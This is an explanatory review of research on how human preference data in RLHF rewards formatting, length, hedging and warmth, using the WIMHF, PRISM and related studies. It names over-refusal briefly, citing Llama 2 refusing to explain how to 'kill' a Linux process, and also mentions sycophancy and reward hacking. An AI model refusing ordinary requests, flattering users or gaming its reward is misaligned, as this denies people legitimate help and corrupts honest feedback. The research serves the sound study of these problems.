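# Formatting and style biases in human preference annotations: lists, hedging and warmth as reward signals

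## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward for wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a second model that predicts these choices, and train the chat model to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI established the usual procedure with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and the method became widely known when the company released ChatGPT at the end of that year. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method's effect as largely stylistic, turning the serviceable replies of an earlier training stage into the warm and engaging ones that users now expect.

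People judge an answer as a whole, so their choices can reward how it is written as well as what it contains. Length is the best-known example, because models trained with RLHF often became wordy. Researchers have since studied whether people's choices also reward itemised lists, hedging (wording that expresses doubt or weakens a claim) and warmth (wording that conveys care, encouragement or closeness to the user).

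### Collecting the pairs

An annotator is a person who compares or rates model answers. Many annotators are paid workers who follow a developer's written instructions. Others are members of the public who vote on a site such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where they compare answers from two anonymous models. Developers ask for comparisons because people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a good one.

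Anthropic's early work had annotators compare two answers on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. Other interfaces use five points with a tie in the middle. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The record is the same whether the annotator slightly preferred the look of a list or caught a serious error in the other answer. Both answers in a pair may be wrong, as Lambert points out, because the label records only that one was judged better than the other.

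### From choices to scores

A reward model is a model that gives any answer a numerical score after training on preference pairs. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

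P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. The formula follows from a simple model of choice described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). In this model, each answer has a fixed worth, but random noise from a Gumbel distribution affects how good it looks to the annotator, who picks whichever answer looks better at that moment.

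For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change it.

A reward model's single score has to reflect everything that influenced the annotator's choice. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things compressed into that score, along with the annotator's culture and the on-screen interface. If chosen answers contain lists more often than rejected ones do, scoring lists higher will usually reduce the loss. The loss doesn't distinguish a list that helped the reader from one that happened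 to accompany better content.

### Training against the scores

The policy is the language model that developers train to produce answers that score well. It writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a brake, a policy can end up writing repetitive or garbled text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the policy is trained to maximise

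average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger β penalizes drift from the starting model more heavily. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used this penalty as of 2026, although many developers of reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, have dropped it.

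The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

probability under the optimal policy = probability under the starting model × e^(score/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Rearranging the objective gives a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy must be that distribution. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) observes that this kind of training reweights answers the starting model could already give. An answer that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability, however high its score.

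An invented example shows how strong the reweighting can be. Suppose that a reward model gives all answers to a prompt the same score, except that it adds 0.6 to those that use a list. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that bonus corresponds to annotators preferring the list version about 65% of the time. If 30% of the starting model's answers use lists, the odds of a list are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43 to 1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by e^(0.6/0.1), or about 403, which raises them to roughly 173 to 1. The trained model then uses lists about 99% of the time, even though annotators would prefer the plain version in about 35% of comparisons.

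The optimal policy uses lists this often because moving from 30% lists to 100% raises the average score by 0.42, while the penalty for the resulting divergence is only 0.12 at this value of β. With a larger β, the optimal policy uses lists less often, 76% of the time at β = 0.3 and 44% at β = 1. Real training runs may not reach the optimum, and a real reward model will give lists a larger bonus on some prompts than on others, so 99% is the rate that training pushes toward if nothing else interferes.

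Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. This makes a reward model's accuracy at picking the chosen answer a poor guide to how far training will push a habit such as list-making.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that rearranges the equation for the optimal policy to express an answer's score in terms of the policy's own probabilities. When that expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z cancels because it depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share. This leaves a loss that developers can use to train the policy directly. A bias towards lists in the pairs can still reach the policy this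 way.

### When a feature is spurious

A spurious feature is a property of an answer that predicts its reward but adds nothing to its true quality once the other properties are fixed. Lamparth and colleagues state the second condition formally. Given a set of answers and a list of measurable features, a feature is spurious if, once the prompt and all the other features are known, knowing this one too would not change the answer's expected true quality.

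A correlation between lists and chosen answers does not show that lists meet this definition, because the same labels could arise for different reasons. Someone changing a tyre has to follow steps in order, and a numbered list makes it easier to find the next one. If annotators choose lists for that reason, the list is part of what makes the answer good. But careful writers may also happen to favour lists, with annotators responding to the care, or annotators may simply like the look of lists.

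Lambert uses a pair of answers about improving sleep only to illustrate formatting, but they also differ in content. One is a single sentence with a few tips. The other has headings, numbered steps and bullet points, and adds advice on morning light, alcohol and when to see a clinician. An annotator who chose the second might have wanted the extra advice and been indifferent to the bullets.

More data of the same kind will not settle whether a feature is spurious. A preference dataset records only choices, not true quality, and Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions fit the same choices equally well. The answer also depends on which other features are considered. If "easy to follow" is one of them, a numbered list may add nothing beyond it and so count as spurious; without it, the same list counts as relevant. A feature can also be useful on some prompts and useless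 on others, as numbering is for the tyre and a letter of condolence respectively.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to investigate further, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for lists.

The easiest evidence to gather is correlation in natural data, the pairs that developers collected for training or evaluation. In 2,500 examples from Skywork, a public dataset behind many open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at the pairs in which only one answer used list formatting. The answer with the list was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. If the two answers had differed in nothing else, the Bradley–Terry formula would turn this rate into a bonus of about 0.64 for a list, but natural answers differ in many ways at once. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses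 natural data on a larger scale, extracting readable features from seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. Such correlations show what a reward model could learn, but not which feature influenced the annotators.

Averaging a reward model's scores over natural answers can mislead in the same way. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative answers also tend to have typos and sloppy formatting. A reward model that penalized those flaws but ignored sentiment would still score the positive answers higher on average.

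Reward model scores on matched pairs avoid much of this. A matched pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, and the average difference in score between them estimates that feature's effect on the reward. Such pairs are hard to make because a language model asked to turn prose into a list will often correct typos too, and the difference in score would then include the effect of the corrections. Reber and colleagues therefore have the language model turn the original into a list and then turn that list back into prose, and they compare the two rewrites. Both have had their typos corrected, so the corrections cancel out.

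The stray changes cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is additive with the effect of the feature. Lists could break the first condition, because a rewrite into bullet points may drop a "because" or an "although" that the rewrite back into prose does not restore. The measured effect can also depend on the starting text, since adding a list to prose and removing one from an answer that originally had it may change the score by different amounts.

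Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. On average, the reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. The instruction used to remove structure can't easily be checked, because the one printed in the appendix is a copy of the instruction for removing flattery, presumably by mistake.

Human judgements on the same matched pairs can show whether people share a reward model's preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of the 100 list pairs and took the majority view. People favoured the structured version about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features in the study. So people largely share these reward models' strong preference for lists when little else differs. The human preference was stronger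 here than in the training data, and the researchers suggest this may be because the feature is more noticeable when isolated. These judgements still don't measure true quality, since readers can like a list without understanding or remembering any more of it. Testing that would take a different experiment, such as watching whether readers change a tyre correctly after reading the instructions.

### Features that resemble hedging or warmth

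Hedging and warmth are harder to recognise than lists, and studies of them can disagree because they count different things under the same name. The invented examples below all reply to a user who has just moved to a new city, wants to take up running, and believes that beginners can safely run hard every day.

| Feature | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Expresses doubt or weakens a claim | "I'm not entirely sure, but that may be too much for a beginner." |
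| Conditional answer | Makes the right choice depend on the person's circumstances or preferences | "If you already exercise, try four runs a week; if you don't, start with two." |
| Clarifying question | Asks for information before answering | "How much exercise do you get at the moment?" |
| Refusal | Declines to do what the user asks | "I can't give advice about exercise." |
| Warmth | Conveys care, encouragement or closeness | "Good for you for starting, and be patient with yourself." |
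| Community-oriented wording | Stresses social ties, shared activity or mutual support | "Join a local running club, so that you have people to train with." |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user regardless of the truth | "You're right, beginners can run hard every day." |

A conditional answer can be entirely confident. The one in the table expresses no doubt about running and is conditional only because the model lacks information about the runner. A hedged answer still commits weakly, whereas a clarifying question postpones the answer and a refusal withholds it. Annotators may have good reason to penalize one of these and not another. For example, Lambert recalls that Llama 2, a chat model Meta released in 2023, refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which ordinarily means stopping a program. Rejecting that reply would not be evidence of a preference for certainty.

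Warmth and sycophancy can just as easily occur separately. A reply can be kind while contradicting the user ("I love the enthusiasm, but running hard every day will probably injure you"), or curt and sycophantic ("Correct. Every day is fine."). Community-oriented wording need not be warm either, since advice to join a running club can be impersonal.

Experiments do not always separate false agreement from ordinary courtesy. Bharadwaj and colleagues created sycophantic versions of answers by asking a language model to make them more agreeable, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language. That instruction produces some of each, so a preference for the result could be a preference for either.

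## What annotators chose in seven preference datasets

Movva and colleagues extracted features without choosing them in advance. They trained a small neural network to find how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, had a language model describe each difference, and then checked which differences predict the annotator's choice. They call the method WIMHF, from the initials of the paper's title.

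A dataset can show a preference for lists only if some of its pairs contain one answer with a list and one without. Movva and colleagues call recurring differences like this measurable preferences, and they call those that also predict the annotator's choice expressed preferences. The measurable preferences in a dataset depend on who or what wrote the answers, and the sources vary a good deal across the five datasets the researchers examined most closely.

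| Dataset | Who chose | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public voting site | Pairs of anonymous models |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | One Llama model, usually with a prompt asking for answers that represent "diverse values" |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators working for Anthropic | Anthropic's early chat models |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants, many discussing contentious topics | 21 models, each answering independently |
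| Reddit | Forum users, through their upvotes | Other forum users |

The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains many harmful requests, and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model. The researchers removed non-English prompts from all seven datasets. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because annotators may choose between those answers based on correctness. The results therefore concern advice, opinion, creative writing and casual conversation.

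### Finding and naming the differences

The first step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result holds information about how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret it. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, separately for each dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code of mostly zeros and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. Here the code has 32 entries, called features, and on average only four are active (nonzero) for any one pair. With so few active at a time, the network reconstructs best when each feature represents a kind of difference that recurs across many pairs.

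A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it, negative if the second does, and zero if the two don't differ in that respect. The choice of 32 features is partly a judgement. On Community Alignment, 128 features yield 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 from 32 features, but a larger share of the 128 duplicate one another. Across the datasets, the larger feature sets don't predict choices any better.

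The second step describes each feature in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses narrative prose, not lists". A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers generate five descriptions per feature, keep the one with the highest fidelity, and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset. Average fidelity was only 0.33, so a short description can leave out much of what a feature measures.

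The third step is a logistic regression for each surviving feature:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when the difference in word count stays fixed. Without the length term, a preference for longer answers could be mistaken for a preference for lists.

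Movva and colleagues express the result in percentage points using a simplified regression that records only which answer has more of the feature. The win-rate change is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature minus its chance when its rival has more. A change of −48 means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 26% of the time and its rival about 74%, not that an answer's chance falls from 50% to 2%. A change of +20 corresponds to a split of about 60 to 40.

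The regression uses natural data, so it shows correlation rather than causation, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. They also corrected the wording of their table captions, from features that "affect preference" in the October 2025 preprint to features that "predict preference" in the ICLR 2026 version. The effect sizes stayed the same.

Each feature has its own regression, so two features that identify the same rejected answers can both show large effects. The researchers partly addressed this by putting each dataset's ten strongest features into one regression. Across five datasets, 47 of the 50 features remained significant, including all ten from Community Alignment. The features are therefore unlikely to be complete duplicates, though their effects may still overlap.

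The share of named features that significantly predicted annotators' choices also varied by dataset. After correction for the number of features tested, it was 29 of 31 in Community Alignment, 15 of 24 in HH-RLHF, 13 of 23 in PRISM, 12 of 25 in Reddit and 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena. Effects of a few points deserve little weight, especially in Chatbot Arena.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared their features with an ordinary reward model, built from Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Across the five main datasets, the features achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

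The features recovered 93% of the improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Part of the gap may arise because the autoencoder's input includes only the answers, so its features can't distinguish a hedge that suits the question from one that is useless. When the researchers added information about how each answer related to its prompt to a regression on the full embeddings, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, while the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01.

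Many Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, so the features can also be checked against those explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features correspond to things people noticed. It is weaker evidence about whether people liked them, because the language model was instructed to count a match even when the explanation and the feature pointed in opposite directions.

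An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses a language model to propose principles that would explain individual choices. Movva and colleagues compared ten features per dataset from each method, and 43 of their own 50 were significant, compared with 28 of 50 from the earlier method. The earlier method also missed the preference for Markdown formatting on Chatbot Arena. It tends to find broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, so the two methods can complement each other.

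### Lists

The preference for lists in Community Alignment is the largest effect in the study. Other datasets mostly show a preference in the same direction, but several features show a preference for answers without lists.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Share of pairs with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose without an outline or letter template | −35 | 10% |
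| Tulu 3 | Coherent, structured instructions, such as lists or steps | +27 | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold | +19 | 45% |
| Tulu 3 | No Markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Continuous prose without numbered lists or unrelated instructions | −12 | 7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Continuous prose instead of a numbered list | +1 | 9% |
| PRISM | One high-level answer without lists or steps | +5 | 16% |
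| Chatbot Arena | Creative content without disclaimers, lists or commentary | +5 | 18% |
| Chatbot Arena | No lists or multiple options or steps | +6 | 22% |

In Bradley–Terry terms, the 74-to-26 split in Community Alignment corresponds to a bonus of about 1.05 for the answer with the list. The Skywork figure is 0.64, without adjustment for length. The Arena figure is smaller, about 0.39, and can't be attributed to lists alone because it covers all Markdown formatting, including headings and bold text. Arena's operators use their own regression to adjust their rankings for the influence of style on votes.

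Some annotators found lists useful. One, choosing among plans for a bicycle tour, explained that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". The stops on a route come in a fixed order, so the list may have been a real improvement, as with the tyre instructions.

The exceptions probably reflect what people had asked for. A user who requests a story doesn't want bullet points or remarks about it. In PRISM, where participants often discussed religion or abortion, there may be nothing to itemise. The six-point effect on Arena is harder to interpret because the feature combines having no lists with not offering several options, and users may have wanted one good answer. All of these effects are much smaller than those favouring structure.

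None of HH-RLHF's 24 named features concerns lists, which suggests that the answers in its pairs seldom differed in their use of lists. A reward model trained only on those pairs would learn little about lists, even if the annotators had strong preferences about them.

### Hedging

Most of the features related to hedging predict rejection, but nearly all of them also involve a failure to answer.

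| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Share of pairs with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct, specific answer | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Answer that depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
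| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging and tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |

The HH-RLHF and PRISM results may largely reflect a dislike of non-answers, since both feature descriptions contrast uncertainty with answering. The penalty disappears when the description covers only how tentative the language is, as in the PKU-SafeRLHF feature (+3). The reward for definite answers in PKU-SafeRLHF comes from another feature, which combines hedging with refusing.

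The cautious framing feature in Arena includes disclaimers, hypothetical wording and claims attributed to third parties. Refusals often contain such language, and refusing the user's request has the largest effect in that dataset, at −31. Some of the 21-point penalty for cautious framing may therefore be due to refusals. A 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content persisted after the researchers controlled for refusals, but they report no such check for cautious framing.

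PRISM's participants disliked both evasion and strong opinions. Responses lost 8 points for asserting definitive opinions and 14 for declining to express any opinion on a controversial topic, and they gained 9 for a neutral tone that avoided partisan language. Movva and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted the model to engage with the topic in a balanced way. Others have compared these ratings with what the same people said they valued in a model.

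Conditional answers made almost no difference in Community Alignment, where the +1 result is a split of about 50.5 to 49.5. But at least one annotator valued such an answer for being conditional. When comparing replies about the language skills that different jobs require, this person preferred the one that distinguished everyday roles from senior and research positions, and complained that another was "too strict". Choices like this can average out to near zero if other annotators, or the same annotator on other questions, preferred a single recommendation.

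Results for clarifying questions were also mixed. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question gained 7 points, but asking the user "why" and avoiding generic requests to "tell me more" each gained 4. Annotators may have been responding to the quality of the question, since a targeted question advances the conversation more than a vague one does.

Even if the annotators had good reasons for their choices, a reward model can learn the wrong thing from them. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF might learn to avoid uncertainty altogether, instead of learning to give a helpful answer where possible. They list this as a feature at risk of reward hacking, in which training raises a score by unintended means.

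### Community and warmth

In Community Alignment, answers that did not emphasise community or social ties gained 20 points over those that did. The feature was active in 17% of pairs. Answers with a related feature, an emphasis on growth, resilience and community support, lost 7 points. The dataset's name refers to its aim of representing different communities' preferences, not to a preference for community-oriented wording.

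On average, annotators in the dataset preferred answers without community content, but one annotator quoted by Movva and colleagues chose an answer that recommended joining a group of locals for a night hike and going to a potluck dinner. The annotator noted approvingly that the answer continued "to describe the social nature of the area", which was relevant to someone planning a trip.

Warm wording helped in some datasets and hurt in others. Offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance gained 10 points on Reddit, and generic emotional support gained 7 on PRISM. In Community Alignment, a focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being lost 5 points. Expressions of affirmation or good wishes made no difference in HH-RLHF, although a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" gained 8 there. On Chatbot Arena, leaving out pleasantries gained 5 points, but a direct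 style with no small talk lost 6. The apparent contradiction may be noise, since so few features were significant in that dataset.

These features also differ in what the warm answer leaves out. On Reddit and PRISM, encouragement replaces actionable advice, which makes its gain more striking. But a forum user writing from experience is doing something different from a chat model expressing sympathy, and a model trained on upvotes for such forum posts could learn to express sympathy instead.

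### Answers written to represent values

The way a dataset's answers were produced can create a preference of this kind, as the case of sustainability shows. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmentally friendly options did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues doubt that indifference to the environment explains this, because 75% of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. In the pairs they looked at, sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. When a beginner asked for help building a website, for instance, the rejected answer opened with the environmental impact of having an online presence, while the chosen answer started with the site's purpose and audience.

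In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe how such answers got into the data. They found that 21 leading models tend to express the same few values, so a set of four answers sampled in the ordinary way often contains nothing for people with other values to choose. To get more variety, they had a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, write several answers at once that "represent diverse values". For everyday prompts, this raised the share of answer sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%.

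The same instruction can also produce answers that focus more on a value than on the user's question. A model asked for diverse values about building a website may write one answer about sustainability, another about community and a third about creativity. PRISM's answers came from 21 models responding independently, and its features mostly concern tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two datasets to these sampling methods.

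They offer the off-topic explanation only for sustainability. Extending it to community content is an inference, but other results in the same dataset support it. Answers gained 19 points by not emphasising technology and 14 by avoiding an economic framing. They lost 6 points by emphasising education and 5 by emphasising the arts. A general dislike of answers built around a theme nobody asked for would explain these results more plausibly than separate dislikes of community, technology, education and the arts. The themes annotators favoured, such as time management (+8) and gradual preparation before taking action (+13), suit everyday requests for plans and advice. The second-largest effect in the dataset, at +36, was for concrete, practical suggestions that didn't reframe the question in ethical, philosophical or systemic terms.

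The first turn of each conversation may have added to the effect. In that turn, Zhang and colleagues showed people three answers written to represent diverse values and one default answer, which the same model wrote under an instruction to be short but complete. If people preferred the default because it focused on the question, they would appear to reject whatever themes the other three contained. They might also appear to favour lists, if the default answers used them more often. This is also an inference, and it can apply to at most half of the comparisons because conversations ran for two to four turns.

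A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues makes this more plausible. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday prompts: a default Llama answer and three that the researchers selected to represent different positions on a value. If all four had been equally attractive, people would have picked the default 25% of the time, but they picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

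Relevance is probably not the whole explanation. Annotators' attitudes also seem to matter, since the effects of sustainability and of community content both varied significantly with political orientation. The prompts also limit what can be concluded from the result about support and companionship. Zhang and colleagues excluded mental and emotional health from the prompts they prepared in advance, although annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts. Someone asking how to cope with loneliness might welcome wording that annoys a person asking about websites. Comparing the effect on prompts that call for social advice and prompts that don't would directly test the off-topic explanation.

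### Conflicts between datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features don't match exactly across datasets. To make the datasets comparable, Movva and colleagues wrote 12 general descriptions and had GPT-5 mini apply them to 10,000 pairs from each of the five main datasets. They then ran the same regression, again controlling for length.

Preferences for structured formatting and direct, relevant answers were among the more consistent across datasets, but preferences for tone varied. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive style with jokes, exclamations or emojis, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of that style. Reddit and Arena users favoured flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF's annotators disfavoured them. Reddit users also favoured a critical stance that emphasised harms, which Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured. In general, Reddit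 and Arena leaned the opposite way from the other three datasets.

The datasets also conflict on safety. HH-RLHF annotators penalized engaging with violent or illegal requests by 14 points, whereas refusing carried the largest penalty on Arena. Developers often combine several datasets to train one model, and standard methods don't represent the disagreement between them. The opposing preferences may cancel out, or those in the larger dataset may dominate. A developer who wants a friendly-sounding model could get either result, depending on the mixture.

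### Differences between annotators

Annotators within a single dataset also disagree. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator. They assumed that these coefficients are normally distributed around the dataset's average and estimated their standard deviation, τ, which is larger when annotators disagree more.

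Prose instead of lists was the most divisive feature. Its average coefficient was −0.37, the lowest in the dataset, and its spread across annotators (τ) was 0.42, while no other feature had a τ above 0.22. The researchers estimate from the fitted normal distribution, rather than from a direct count, that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. This suggests that training on the average preference would give nearly a fifth of these annotators the format they like less.

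The preference varied significantly with age, education and gender, but these differences don't explain why someone prefers prose. By contrast, nearly all annotators were indifferent to a focus on emotions and empathy. Its average coefficient (−0.02) and τ (0.08) were both among the smallest in the dataset. For the requests in Community Alignment, this kind of warmth seems to have mattered little to most people, rather than appealing to some and putting off others.

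### Flipping labels and personalising format

Developers who use a feature to identify a preference they don't want can then find the pairs that express it and change them. Movva and colleagues tried this with refusals on Chatbot Arena. When the refusal feature was strong, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the edited data.

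They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a reward model must pick the best answer. Before the change, the model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels flipped, it was right on 46.2%, still less than half. Its performance on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

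Flipping the same labels also changed Arena's Elo rankings, so a model's rank there depends partly on how often it refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Flipping labels overrules the annotators, which is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for style. Flipping them to favour prose would replace the annotators' taste with a developer's, and would be wrong where lists help, as with bicycle routes. The researchers did not try label flipping on lists or hedging.

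For lists, they tested personalisation instead. They first fitted a shared model to the choices of annotators who had contributed relatively little data. For each of the more active annotators, they then used between one and 16 conversations to adjust only the coefficient for prose against lists. A penalty kept the adjusted value close to the shared one unless the annotator's choices gave good reason to move it. This improved the prediction of the annotator's remaining choices by up to 1.1% in AUC. When only a few conversations were available, the gain was larger if the researchers picked those in which the answers differed most in their use of lists.

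The improvement is small, but it comes from one coefficient out of dozens. Movva and colleagues limited the adjustment to format because a system that adapts freely to each user might also learn their politics and give them answers that confirm it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has the related aim of letting people read and edit, in plain language, what a preference model has inferred. The experiment on lists only predicted choices, and no one has tested whether a chat model trained this way would satisfy the people who prefer paragraphs.

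## What the PRISM raters said they wanted and what they rated highly

In a survey they completed before talking to any model, PRISM's participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was to them that a model's answers be helpful, factual, safe, creative and so on. Helpfulness had the highest average, 89.6, followed by factuality at 88.7. The survey had no slider for length, lists or friendly wording. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants then gave to 29,347 answers.

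Each conversation began with up to four models answering the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues calculated 12 features from the text of each answer and fitted a regression:

rating = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect

The conversation effect accounts for whatever the answers to one prompt share, including the topic and how generously the participant rates overall. The model effect accounts for each model's overall quality, and the position effect accounts for any advantage from an answer's place on the screen. A feature's weight is the number of rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in it, with the other features held fixed.

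### What went with higher ratings

| Feature | What the researchers counted | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with list items, headings or bold text | +1.93 |
| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "some people argue" or "depends on" | +0.65 |
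| Positive sentiment | A rule-based score for positive tone | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" or "I am so glad" | +0.09 |
| Caution markers | Words such as "risk" or "be careful" | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight of the 12 features. Its weight was also positive in later turns (+1.84), where participants compared two answers from the same model. But ratings in a typical conversation spanned 52 points, so any single feature explained little of the difference between ratings. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%.

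Lists were associated with higher ratings even when length was held fixed, whereas Movva and colleagues found a small advantage in PRISM for single, high-level answers without lists. Chen and colleagues also estimate that the weight people give to lists varies with a standard deviation of 1.97 points. If the weights are normally distributed, about 16% of participants would rate answers with lists lower, close to the 18% of Community Alignment annotators who prefer paragraphs.

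The two measures of warmth had almost no average effect. These averages may miss some of the effect of warmth because the model effect also includes style, so if one model was always warm, any benefit would appear in the model effect instead. The weight on positive sentiment seems to have varied between conversations by roughly three points in either direction, which suggests that a cheerful tone helped on some prompts and hurt on others. The estimates show no such variation for validation phrases, but the list of those phrases mixes sympathy ("I completely understand") with agreement ("you are right").

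None of the features measures hedging directly. Neither the caution list nor the refusal list includes expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure", and "risk" counts as caution even when risk is the topic. The result for caution markers therefore shows only that warnings and safety vocabulary made little difference to ratings. Refusal language lowered ratings, though by about one point less on controversial topics.

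These answers date from late 2023 and had a median length of 57 words. A length cap cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. Raters who prefer 80 words to 50 may not prefer 800 to 500. The weights are also only correlations, and longer answers may have contained more useful material.

### Inferring quality from visible cues

Chen and colleagues interpret their results with the lens model of judgement, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond introduced in 1955. In this model, a reader can't directly observe some of the qualities that matter. Someone who asks for a recipe can't see whether it will work, so they infer how helpful it is from visible cues, such as its length, its numbered steps or an apology at the top, and rate it accordingly. The rating goes wrong when the reader relies on a cue more than its real connection with quality justifies.

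PRISM participants also rated their preferred first answer on seven attributes, so the data can be used to test whether people infer an answer's qualities from its style. They rated answers with more lists and headings as more helpful (a standardized association of 0.07) and more creative (0.06), and longer answers as more factual and informative (0.09). Caution markers had no positive association with perceived safety (−0.01), and the density of numbers and names had almost none with perceived factuality (0.01).

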